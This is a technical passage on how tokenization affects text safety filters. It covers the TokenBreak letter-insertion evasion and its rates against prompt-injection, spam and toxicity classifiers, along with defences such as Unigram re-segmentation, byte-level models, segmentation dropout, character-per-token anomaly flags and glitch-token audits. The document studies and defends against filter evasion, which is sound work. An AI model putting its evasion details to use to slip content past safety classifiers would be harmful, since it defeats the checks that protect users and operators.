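Unigram keeps "offer" whole by a wide margin with the first set of probabilities, but with the second it splits the word just as WordPiece does. Because "c" and "er" are equally probable here, the result changes once "coff" becomes more probable than "offer". Unigram therefore protects a word only if the competing chunks are rare.

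Keeping "offer" whole when splitting "coffer" into c + offer can also cause false positives, because a coffer is a chest for valuables. A filter that receives these tokens from "the museum bought an oak coffer" may treat a harmless sentence as advertising.

Leading spaces complicate this in real vocabularies. Even a Unigram tokenizer may give the "offer" inside "coffer" a different number from the "offer" that follows a space. The filter then recognizes the "offer" inside "coffer" only if it has learned in training that both tokens mean the same thing.

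### The TokenBreak results

Schulz and colleagues tested such changes on nine filters, one for each combination of three tasks (spam, toxicity and prompt injection) and three tokenization methods, with 1,000 samples per filter. They calculated evasion rates using only texts that the filter had caught before the change.

| Method | Model families that use it | Evasion rate across the three tasks |
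|---|---|---|
| Unigram | DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | 0% |
| BPE | RoBERTa | 2.09% to 25.26% |
| WordPiece | BERT, DistilBERT | 11.90% to 78.93% |

The same researchers explain how they arrived at this comparison in *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), a post for their employer, the security company HiddenLayer. They first tried the change on many public classifiers, then looked for something the resistant ones had in common, and found only that they used Unigram tokenizers. After that, they could predict the outcome from the model family, because DistilBERT filters always failed and DeBERTa-v2 and v3 filters never did. Their main advice is to choose a filter with a Unigram tokenizer.

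They also checked whether the altered text still worked on a target. In three examples, a BPE filter caught the original and missed the altered version, and the language model behind it handled both versions the same way. None of the three led to a harmful answer, so the evasion rates are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

A filter with zero evasion can still miss attacks. The Unigram filter for prompt injection caught only 35.6% of the unaltered samples, so its zero evasion rate is based on far fewer than 1,000 texts.

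### How far to trust the Unigram result

Each combination of task and method has only one filter, so the tokenizer, the architecture and the training data all change together. DeBERTa may resist added letters because of its Unigram tokenizer, another part of its design, or its training data. Predicting the outcome from the model family doesn't show which of these is the cause, since models in the same family usually share a tokenizer.

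Evasion rates varied widely within each tokenization method, which suggests that other factors matter a great deal. The worst WordPiece filter had more than six times the evasion rate of the best one, and the best WordPiece filter did better than the worst BPE filter.

Other studies have evaded Unigram filters. Chester evaded Prompt Guard 2 by adding words that merged with their neighbours. Hackett and colleagues tested two versions of a Protect AI filter built on the same DeBERTa-v3 model. Their character changes got past the older version 77.32% of the time and the newer one 20.26%. Part of that gap exists because the older version missed more texts even without the changes. After subtracting those misses, the changes still got past the older version on at least 41% of the texts it had originally caught, and past the newer one on at least 5%. Both versions share a base model, so the difference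 probably comes from training.

How well a tokenizer copes also depends on how the word was changed. An added letter leaves the original word intact inside the new one, so a tokenizer can still recover it. If a letter is replaced, no segmentation can recover the word, because "ofter" doesn't contain "offer". Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing one letter with a random character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for deleting a whole word. The gap was widest for T5's SentencePiece tokenizer, which uses Unigram. An operator who chose Unigram for its results on added letters might find that it does no better, or even worse, on ordinary typing errors.

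### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

To separate the tokenizer from everything else, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen language models with about a billion parameters each, not counting their embeddings. The models had the same architecture, the same starting values, the same sources of training text and the same number of training tokens. Only the tokenizers differed. The researchers then asked easy multiple-choice questions that most of the models got right, and asked them again after native speakers had introduced realistic changes such as typing errors, missing accents or unusual characters. They scored each model by the share of its accuracy that it lost:

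(accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version) / accuracy on the original

Losses are relative, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25%. The table shows five of the fourteen. "Noise" includes typing errors, scanning errors, look-alike letters and wrong spacing, and "styling" means decorative characters such as circled letters. The average in the last column excludes styling.

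| Tokenizer | Method | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Styling | Average of all 11 categories | Average without styling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% | 14% |
| ByT5 | bytes | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% | 19% |
| XGLM | Unigram | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% | 23% |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 11% | 18% | 61% | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 7% | 14% | 53% | 25% | 22% |

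XGLM, the Unigram model, seems to have a small advantage over mBERT and GPT-2, but all of it comes from the styling column. When that column is excluded, XGLM lost slightly more than the other two. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the styling result to XGLM's normalizer, which applies NFKC. An operator can get the same benefit with any tokenizer by applying NFKC first.

This doesn't directly contradict the TokenBreak results. These models were answering questions rather than classifying messages, and nobody was trying to fool them. XGLM is also just one Unigram tokenizer, and it differs from the others in its vocabulary and training text, not only in its method. But if Unigram made models robust in general, some sign of it should appear here.

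TokenMonster did best, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens learned entirely from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did well because it limits how many ways the same word can be tokenized. For example, "hello" gets the same token with or without a space in front. But the model was less accurate on the unaltered questions, so an operator would give up some performance on ordinary text.

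A larger model did not help much. Three models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer lost 26% at 300 million parameters, 26% at one billion and 22% at seven billion. A bigger filter with the same tokenizer will probably not solve the problem.

*Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) compared tokenizers on ordinary tasks and found that Unigram gave the best overall results. In text classification, plain BPE with a large vocabulary did worse than the alternatives. These results cover accuracy on normal text, not resistance to evasion, but they suggest that an operator can choose Unigram without giving up accuracy.

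### Splitting with Unigram before a BPE or WordPiece classifier

An operator can't simply swap a trained classifier's tokenizer, but Schulz and colleagues propose a way around this, in which Unigram chooses the cuts and the classifier keeps its own numbers. With "coffer", it works like this:

1. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text and produces c + offer.
2. A program looks up "c" and "offer" in the classifier's vocabulary and takes the numbers it finds there.
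3. The classifier scores those numbers, which now include the one for "offer".

If the classifier's vocabulary lacks a piece that Unigram produces, the program has to cut that piece further. The builder also has to decide how to translate pieces that fall inside a word. With WordPiece, a strict translation of the "offer" in "coffer" would use ##offer, which may be missing from the classifier's vocabulary or poorly learned. Using the word-initial entry, offer, gives the classifier a token it has learned better, but also makes "coffer" look more like two words.

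The method lowered the average evasion rate from 33.09% to 12.63%, a reduction of about 62%, without any retraining. This is also the best evidence that segmentation itself matters. Only the segmentation changed, while the classifiers and the altered texts stayed the same, so the drop can't come from a different architecture or different training data.

Schulz and colleagues don't report the translated versions' accuracy on unaltered text, which is a serious omission. The classifier learned from canonical segmentations, and translation gives it unfamiliar ones even when nobody has tampered with the message. Even the much larger models that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse on randomly chosen segmentations. Unigram's segmentations are more sensible than random ones, which may reduce the loss, but a small classifier may also be less accurate on unfamiliar segmentations. The test samples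 were all texts that a filter ought to catch, so the results can't show whether translation causes extra false alarms such as the oak coffer.

An operator should therefore run the same harmless and harmful messages through both versions before switching. Alternatively, the operator can score each message under both segmentations, much as a service can score both the original and cleaned text. This still catches everything the original filter caught, but, as with scoring both texts, it takes more computation and raises more false alarms.

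Translation also has Unigram's weakness. If the competing chunk is common, Unigram picks coff + er, and the translated classifier receives the same input as it would without the defence.

### Classifiers that read bytes or characters

A classifier can also use bytes as tokens instead of a learned vocabulary. In bytes, "offer" is 111, 102, 102, 101, 114, and "coffer" is the same five numbers with 99 in front. Because each byte is its own token, the start of "offer" can't merge with the letter before it.

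*Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025), which tests such models as text classifiers, describes three well-known designs:

- **ByT5** has much the same structure as the T5 language model but takes in raw bytes. Its vocabulary has 259 entries, 256 of them for bytes.
- **CANINE** takes in Unicode characters and shortens the sequence before most of its layers process it.
- **Charformer** takes in bytes and learns how to group them, so it keeps some of the efficiency of subword tokens.

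Google's Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity, adopted Charformer. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) explain how Charformer groups bytes in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. At every position, the model takes blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and averages the values inside each block. A small layer scores the four blocks, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. For example, scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 become weights of 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. The model adds up the blocks in those proportions, so the four-byte block contributes most in this example. Finally, it averages neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence.

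A subword tokenizer splits "coffer" in a single way, such as c + offer or coff + er, whereas Charformer can blend several groupings, using weights it learns along with the rest of the model. Its blocks still start at fixed intervals, so with two-byte blocks "offer" becomes of, fe, r and "coffer" becomes co, ff, er. The model mixes each byte with its neighbours before forming the blocks, which should soften the effect of such shifts.

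### What bytes cost

Text is longer in bytes than in tokens. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of an English sentence that takes 200 tokens or about 1,000 bytes. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so five times the length means about 25 times as many comparisons. A window of 512 bytes holds about as much English as 100 tokens, so a long message needs more windows. Scripts that need several bytes per character fill the window sooner.

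A byte-level model's smaller embedding table partly offsets the extra resources it needs to process longer sequences. The BERT model that Lees and colleagues used as a baseline had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens with 768 values each, so its embedding table held about 154 million of the model's 235 million parameters. A table of the same width with 259 entries would hold 0.2 million.

Grouping the bytes recovers much of the speed. Lees and colleagues started from a byte-level T5 model that ran at 18.3 training steps per second on their hardware. Charformer's grouping raised that to 26.5, and replacing the half of the model that writes text with a small scoring layer raised it to 32.9. In a load test on a single chip, the resulting 102-million-parameter model had a median delay of 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second. The larger version Google deployed took about 200 milliseconds, though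 it had very little traffic at the time and part of the delay came from waiting to batch requests.

According to *Kronecker Embeddings*, the newer Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches of varying length, depending on how predictable they are, and matches token-based language models at scale. That result doesn't show whether a safety classifier built this way would resist evasion.

### How well they resist altered text

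Early evidence favoured byte-level models. *ByT5* (2021) compared a byte-level model with mT5, a related token-based model, under five kinds of noise, such as dropped characters and random capitals. It concluded that models without a tokenizer are more robust to noise across many tasks.

In a closer comparison, Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three subword models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) to judge how similar two sentences are, using the same recipe for each. When they replaced 10% of the characters at random, CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the subword models kept between 49% and 55%. When they deleted 10% of the words instead, all four kept between 85% and 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only when the noise broke up tokens, as one would expect if tokenization caused the difference. However, the four models had different pretraining, so the comparison is less clean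 than one that changes only the tokenizer.

Training can provide some of the same resistance. When Tao and colleagues included altered text in BERT's training, its score under the same noise rose from 52% to 59% of the original, still well short of CANINE.

Altıntaş and colleagues found a more modest benefit in a more tightly controlled comparison. Their ByT5 model lost only 4% of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, the smallest loss of the fourteen models. On English noise it lost 14%, which was about average. It also trained on far less text, because 100 billion tokens amount to about 100 gigabytes for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Using bytes seems to help with misspelt words but does not make a model robust to everything.

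Lees and colleagues provide the evidence closest to a working safety filter. They replaced letters in English comments with digits, symbols or similar substitutes that people can still read, at rates from 0% to 50%. They then measured AUC, the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one. All the models scored similarly on the original comments. The byte-level model beat the others at every rate above zero, but every model got worse as the rate rose.

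After training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte-level model reached 86.0, which restored its original performance. The small version of mT5, which is token-based, reached 84.5, about two points below its original score and 1.5 points below the byte-level model. An operator who already has a token-based filter may therefore gain more from better training examples than from replacing the model.

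Pretraining data confounds the comparison with mT5. Google had pretrained its byte-level model partly on billions of real online comments, which are full of odd spellings, and mT5 was not trained on them. The BERT baseline was, but it also did worse than the byte-level model on the altered comments, which suggests that the pretraining data doesn't explain the whole advantage.

On unaltered text, no model did best on every test. The small byte-level model averaged an AUC of 91.0 across twelve languages, compared with 90.6 for an mT5 model with more than twice as many parameters. In English alone, the BERT baseline scored 98.2 and the byte-level model 97.7. The larger mT5 model did best on a test of hateful tweets that none of these models had trained for. After further training on hateful messages that use emoji, the byte-level model classified 90.0% correctly and the small mT5 model 86.0%.

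### Perspective API is closing

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, deployed the larger byte-level model in December 2021 for ten new languages. The languages that Perspective already supported, including English, kept their older models at first, so Perspective's earlier record in English is not evidence about byte-level classifiers.

The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate service for this task, so the closure is not evidence that the byte-level design failed.

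Many organizations will have to replace Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that large publishers used it for their comment sections. They also describe problems unrelated to tokenization that would weaken any filter. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this limit.

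Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. An operator who kept the same threshold would have let far more text through.

Nobody will be able to get new scores from Perspective after it shuts down. Operators who still rely on it should score a sample of their own messages before the end of December and keep the results, so that they can compare a replacement on the same texts. For those who miss the deadline, it helps that Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Anyone who wants their own byte-level filter can fine-tune a public model such as ByT5 or CANINE.

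### Misspellings and look-alike letters

A classifier that reads bytes avoids a tokenizer's arbitrary cuts, but it still has to learn which spellings mean the same thing. "Ofter" matches "offer" in four of five bytes, which gives a byte-level model more evidence that the words are related than an unrelated token would. But "otter" matches "offer" in three bytes and means something different. To tell the three words apart, the model needs suitable examples or context from the rest of the sentence.

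Look-alike letters are a worse problem for models that read bytes or characters, because the letters look the same only on a screen. In UTF-8, the Latin "a" is the single byte 97, while the Cyrillic "а" is the two bytes 208 and 176. A character-level model receives the code point 1072 instead of 97. Nothing in these values indicates that the letters look alike, so the model has to learn each substitution separately. Invisible characters also remain in the sequence, and a zero-width space in the middle of a word adds three bytes.

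In the styling results, byte-level tokenization did little to help with decorative characters. ByT5, which reads bytes, lost 53% of its accuracy on them, the same as the average for the fourteen models. XGLM, whose normalizer converts many of these characters into ordinary letters, lost 11%. A byte-level classifier therefore needs the same text normalization as any other.

### Which filter to choose

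An operator choosing among existing filters should give more weight to measured performance on altered messages than to the tokenization method. If two filters do equally well on those messages and on ordinary traffic, it is reasonable to choose one that uses Unigram, which is more likely to keep a word whole after someone adds a letter. Operators should be especially wary of WordPiece filters, given evasion rates as high as 78.93%.

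If the operator can't retrain an existing BPE or WordPiece filter, translation through Unigram is worth trying, provided the filter stays accurate on unaltered messages. If the operator can retrain it, adding altered examples to the training data is probably an easier first step, and it also covers changes that no tokenizer can repair.

A byte-level model makes most sense for short messages in many languages, with a lot of slang, emoji and inventive spelling. Google built its own byte-level model for a similar purpose. For long English documents, splitting text into bytes adds more computation because the sequences are longer, and the benefit is likely to be smaller.

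## Training on varied segmentations and flagging unusual ones

Operators can retrain a filter on altered examples, but they can't list every alteration in advance. They can also train it on unchanged text that the tokenizer splits in different ways, so the model learns each word as several sets of pieces. Operators who can't retrain the filter can measure how each message splits and flag unusual results as suspicious.

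### One sentence, several segmentations

Kudo introduced this training for translation models in 2018 and called it subword regularization. Each time a sentence comes up in training, the tokenizer draws one of its possible splits at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The model might get "unhug" as un + hug on one pass and as u + n + hug on another. A setting called α controls how strongly the draw favours probable splits:

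chance of a split = P(split)^α / (sum of P^α over all the candidate splits)

In the toy Unigram vocabulary, un + hug is 5.8 times as probable as u + n + hug. If the tokenizer samples from only these two segmentations, it draws un + hug 85% of the time when α is 1 and 59% of the time when α is 0.2, one of the values Kudo used.

Kudo's method needs the probabilities of a Unigram tokenizer. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a simpler way to vary the output of BPE. At each step, the tokenizer lists every join it could make and drops each one with probability *p*. It then makes the highest-ranked join that is left, and stops if none is left. With the three joining rules from the toy example and *p* = 0.1, "hugs" works out like this:

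1. From h, u, g, s, the only possible join is u + g. The tokenizer drops it 10% of the time and stops at h + u + g + s.
2. Otherwise it has h, ug, s, and the only possible join is h + ug. It drops this one 10% of the time, which gives h + ug + s in 9% of all cases.
3. In the remaining 81% it reaches the usual hug + s.

Setting *p* to 0 gives ordinary BPE, and setting it to 1 splits text into single letters. Provilkov and colleagues trained with *p* at 0.1 for most languages and set it to 0 afterwards, so the finished model gets ordinary segmentations and runs about as fast as before.

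They tested translation with misspelt input, in which each word had a 10% chance of losing, gaining or changing a letter. The misspellings lowered the scores of ordinary models by about 3 points of BLEU, a 100-point scale for translation quality, and those of models trained with dropout by about 2. None of the models had been trained on these misspellings. Dropout probably helped because ordinary BPE almost never splits common words into parts, so models learn the tokens for those parts badly. After training with dropout, tokens with similar spellings had more similar embeddings.

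*MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) offers a similar method for WordPiece, which many safety classifiers use. The method hides random vocabulary entries while the tokenizer searches for the longest match. If "hug" is hidden, the toy WordPiece tokenizer splits "hugs" into hu + ##gs. Training this way improved BERT's accuracy and helped text classifiers that weren't built on BERT.

### Training language models on random splits

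*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (April 2026) tests whether such training also protects against someone who deliberately chooses the segmentation. The models ranged from 50 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers varied the segmentation in pretraining, in fine-tuning, and in solved examples placed in a finished model's prompt.

Fine-tuning gave the clearest benefit. A Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary segmentations, scored 94.0% on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words ends in "o". Its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the questions were segmented at random. Fine-tuning on enough random segmentations eliminated this drop.

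The researchers then searched for the segmentation of each question most likely to produce a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% with the best alternative, which sampled evenly from all segmentations with a given number of splits. An older method that repeatedly cuts one token in two gave less protection, partly because it can't produce every segmentation. It can't turn "revolution" into re + vol + ution because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

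Varying the segmentation of only the examples in the prompt requires no training. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 18.8% under the search with five ordinary examples and between 45% and 51% with randomly split ones, still far below its 83.8% on ordinary questions.

Training on random splits hurt performance on normal text more during pretraining than during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy on ordinary questions was between 92.8% and 96.2%. Pretraining on random splits raised the 50-million-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.8 to 53.1. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.8 to 5 points. Pretraining does more harm partly because the model also learns to write in unusual segmentations. A classifier should avoid that problem because it only returns a label.

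On the TokSuite questions, the same small model lost about one point overall but improved from 29.3% to 41.5% on words with neighbouring-key typing errors. Its score on contractions fell by more than that gain. These percentages are consistent with sets of about 41 questions, so the improvement may be five more correct answers.

An operator who wants to try BPE-dropout should count the splits it produces instead of copying the usual dropout rate, *p*. With Llama 3's tokenizer, a rate of 0.1 added an average of only 0.75 splits to a fifteen-word sentence, while 0.5 added 22. In Provilkov and colleagues' experiments, a rate of 0.1 made sentences about a quarter longer in tokens.

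All these tests used question answering rather than a safety classifier. The search also requires control over token numbers, so for a service that accepts only text, the misspelling results are more relevant than the jump from 6.1% to 69.6%.

### What the robustness bound guarantees

The April study also gives a mathematical limit on how far a model's output can move when someone changes at most *k* of its input tokens. The limit is a constant times the square root of *k*, so allowing four times as many changed tokens doubles it. The constant grows with the size of the model's weights, including those in its embedding table.

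The proof assumes a single-layer transformer, while real filters have many layers. It also assumes embeddings of limited size and activation functions (the simple curves a network applies to its internal values) whose output never changes faster than their input. Finally, it treats a change of segmentation as replacing tokens one for one, but splitting a token in two adds a token and shifts every later token by one position.

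The training method doesn't appear in the formula either. Training on random splits could lower the bound only by making the weights smaller, and the proof doesn't show that it does. After such fine-tuning, the researchers measured more similar values inside the model for different segmentations of the same word. This supports the idea but isn't a guarantee, so an operator can't use the bound to certify a filter.

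### Weaker robustness outside English

Models tolerate unusual segmentations fairly well in English, but a July 2026 study, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that they tolerate them less well in other languages. It tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. When the segmentation was random, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its accuracy on average, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

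Accuracy tended to fall most in languages that a tokenizer already cuts into many pieces and in languages with less training text, such as Basque and Hungarian. Longer input explains little of this. With segmentations at most 5% longer than the ordinary one, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, but from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi. An operator who tests a multilingual filter only in English will therefore probably overestimate it.

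The researchers also fine-tuned on 1,116 English science questions, either repeating each question in its ordinary segmentation or giving it in many different ones, and then tested in all the languages.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary segmentation | Accuracy, random segmentation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
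| 30 copies, split in different ways | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Varied copies did slightly better than identical ones, and the benefit carried over from English to other languages. But repetition alone accounts for most of the improvement, and the relative loss ended at its starting level. The study calls the method an effective mitigation, which seems too strong because the model is just as sensitive to segmentation as before.

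The April study had removed nearly all of the loss. It trained its models on about nine times as many questions, tested them on the same kind of question, and used a learning rate 40 times higher, so the models changed much more. Random splits will probably help when there is plenty of training data that resembles the filter's real work, and do little otherwise.

### Nine kinds of altered toxic text

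Random splits prepare a model for unfamiliar pieces, but people who evade toxicity filters change the text itself and keep inventing new ways to do it. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to a detector as new kinds of alteration appear. Its dataset has about 38,000 comments, each altered in one of nine ways. Five of these insert, repeat, swap or remove characters, or replace them with look-alikes. The other four mask letters with symbols, use abbreviations, add distracting words, or add an introduction in which the writer poses as an expert.

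Nine existing detectors and moderation services lost between 14.4% and 35.8% of their accuracy on the altered comments. Several scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. These figures overstate the everyday problem because Kang and colleagues kept only comments that had already fooled a detector.

They then fine-tuned a BERT classifier on one kind of alteration at a time. Each classifier did well on the kind it was trained on, worse on almost all the others, and no better than guessing on many. Harmless comments had the same alterations as toxic ones, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting alterations.

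In continual training, a detector learns each new kind as it appears, but it may forget earlier ones. To limit this, ContiGuard keeps a few old examples and strengthens the internal features that best separate toxic from harmless text. It also uses GPT-4o mini to generate a note on what each altered comment might mean, which the classifier receives along with the comment. The table shows average accuracy after training on all nine kinds.

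| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One kind after another, with no precautions | 78.26% |
| ContiGuard without the notes | 81.97% |
| ContiGuard without the stored examples | 84.67% |
| All nine kinds together | 85.88% |
| ContiGuard | 86.47% |

ContiGuard's small lead over training on all the examples together probably comes from the notes a language model writes about each message. ContiGuard was already three points ahead after the first kind of alteration, when there was nothing yet to forget, and without the notes it finished almost four points behind. An operator who has kept the old examples can therefore retrain on all of them and get nearly the same accuracy without having a language model comment on every message. GPT-4o mini alone could not replace the classifier, since it scored only 69.5% on the altered comments.

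The table has no results for a tenth kind of alteration. The closest evidence is a test on comments that people had altered themselves, in a mixture of ways. Kang and colleagues report that ContiGuard scored higher on these comments than on their own dataset, probably because real alterations are milder.

### Counting characters per token

Tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so a low ratio of characters to tokens suggests that a text is unusual, and the ratio is easy to compute. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) shows this with a passage of 613 characters. GPT-4o's tokenizer split it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaced every letter, the same number of characters took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

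To illustrate the calculation with a harmless sentence, suppose a tokenizer has a token for each word below and attaches each space to the text that follows it.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| please water the garden tomorrow morning | 40 | 6 | 6.7 |
| please w a t e r the g a r d e n tomorrow morning | 49 | 15 | 3.3 |
| The same sentence with a space between all its letters | 69 | 35 | 2.0 |

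For Llama 3.2's tokenizer, Zychlinski and Kainan set the threshold at 2.71 and flag anything below it. That catches the last row but not the middle one, where ordinary words raise the average. To catch such cases, they slide a small window along the text and score each stretch separately. A five-token window over "w a t e r", including the space before it, contains ten characters, so it scores 2.0 and is flagged.

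Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including Base64 and reversed text. The best thresholds were between 2.69 and 2.92, depending on the tokenizer, and classified more than 99% of the texts correctly. They apparently chose the thresholds using the same texts, which inflates the measured accuracy. Only one text in six was a normal prompt, so the method could wrongly flag about 1% of normal prompts and still be 99.8% accurate overall.

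These encodings alter nearly the whole message, but adding a single letter to one word barely changes the number of characters per token. If "water" gained a letter and split into two tokens, the example sentence would have 41 characters and 7 tokens, or 5.9 characters per token. Checking this ratio therefore doesn't protect against the small edits that got past the BPE and WordPiece filters.

### Names, code and other languages

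A low score shows that the tokenizer has few long tokens for a text, and many innocent texts fit that description.

- **Names.** Suppose a tokenizer cuts the surname Wojciechowska into five pieces. Its thirteen letters then give 2.6 characters per token, below Llama's threshold. A whole message would absorb this, but a short window might not, and the false alarms would fall mostly on people whose names are rare in the tokenizer's training text.
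- **Code.** The line "x = a[i] + b[j]" has 15 characters. If every name and symbol is one token, it takes 11 tokens and scores 1.4.
- **Numbers.** With Llama's three-digit groups, the order number 40718 takes two tokens and scores 2.5.
- **Other scripts.** A Chinese word often has only one or two characters, so even a tokenizer that keeps it whole scores below the threshold.

Zychlinski and Kainan found that the method worked much less well for Chinese and Arabic. They suggest first separating such texts from English with GPT-2's tokenizer, which breaks most non-Latin characters into several tokens. This prevents some false alarms but leaves altered Chinese or Arabic text unchecked.

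The count is almost uninformative for some languages. The July study found nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian, that Qwen3's tokenizer already splits almost into single characters, so tampering can't break the text up much further. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about 13 possible segmentations with that tokenizer, compared with roughly 10^60 with Gemma 3's. An operator should use real messages to set a separate threshold for each language and for code, and turn the signal off where normal and altered text get similar scores.

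### Finding altered words and repairing them

Two other signals can support the count. One is rarity, which means looking each word up in a list of word frequencies. The other is surprisal, which measures how improbable a token is, according to a language model, given the text before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In "the ice meltde", the misspelt word is rare, its pieces are improbable after "the ice", and it probably takes more tokens than "melted". Computing surprisal requires running a second model, but a small one is enough. Correctly spelt names and technical terms can also be rare and improbable, so the three signals share some false alarms.

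In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues combined all three signals and also tried to repair the words they flagged. They swapped neighbouring letters in 10% of the words in reading and mathematics questions. The detector, which never had access to the original text, flagged a word if most of the signals agreed. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the altered words and is usually right when it flags one, was between 0.77 and 0.81. Using only tokens per character gave 0.70 to 0.75, so most of the detector's performance came from the signal that takes the least computation.

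The repair step replaced each flagged word with the most common dictionary word within two edits. It restored the original word in 67% of altered cases, and a more cautious version did so in 70%. The false-repair rate, apparently the share of rewritten words that had nothing wrong with them, was 22% to 25%. Repair did not significantly improve results in any of the eight combinations of four models and two tasks, and it made one significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues argue that a fluent wrong word does more damage than a misspelling because it changes the meaning and removes the sign that something is wrong.

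Asking a model to correct the whole text first could be much worse. When Llama 3.1 8B did this for reading comprehension questions with typing errors, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

The number of extra tokens is also a poor guide to how much harm an alteration does. Adding errors typical of scanned text to 20% of the words in mathematics questions increased the token count by 15%, but Llama 3.3 70B answered 93% correctly, compared with 95% on clean text. Swapping letters in 10% of the words increased the token count by only 5% but lowered accuracy to 79%. The scanning errors probably did little damage because the pieces they produced were common in the training data.

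An altered number may show no sign of the change. Turning 15 into 51, for example, gives another valid number with the same token count, and there is no dictionary word to compare it with. But of the questions they had first answered correctly, the models got 77% wrong when the alteration affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Important numbers therefore still need an exact check by code.

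Given these error rates, a flag should lead to another check, not an automatic rewrite or block. The service can keep the original text, log which signal fired, and send the message to a slower classifier or a person. Disagreement between two classifiers can be another signal. An operator who tries repairing the text can score both the original and the repaired copy, as with cleaned text.

Alterations heavy enough to stand out also make the text harder for the target to understand. The four smaller models that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged 74% on clean questions and less than 40% when 30% of the words had typing errors. Stronger models handle errors better, but GPT-5.4 still fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when 10% of the words had errors. Messages with one or two well-chosen changes are more worrying, because the target still understands them and these signals mostly miss them.

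## Auditing a vocabulary for glitch tokens

Counting characters per token misses glitch tokens because the tokenizer keeps these strange strings whole. The most famous one, " SolidGoldMagikarp", has 18 characters with its leading space and is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. A filter that flags text with few characters per token would therefore pass it easily, even though some models have hardly learned it.

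### SolidGoldMagikarp and its cause

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported on the forum LessWrong that certain strings made language models behave oddly. When people asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute".

Glitch tokens can arise because a tokenizer learns its vocabulary from one collection of text and the model often trains on another. If a username is common in the first collection and almost absent from the second, it gets its own token, but the model has hardly any examples for learning that token's embedding. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested this idea on models that share a tokenizer. For each model, they counted how many of the thousand or so most suspicious entries the model could not reproduce.

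| Tokenizer | Model | Entries that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

A token can be a glitch token in one model and harmless in another with the same vocabulary, so a published list for the tokenizer is only a starting point. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer and had the fewest failures. OLMo reused that tokenizer with a different training set and had many more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, but Land and Bartolo did not confirm it in GPT-2.

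BPE also produces glitch tokens by keeping intermediate chunks, such as "safeguar", after merging them into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and the leftover fragment " TheNitrome".

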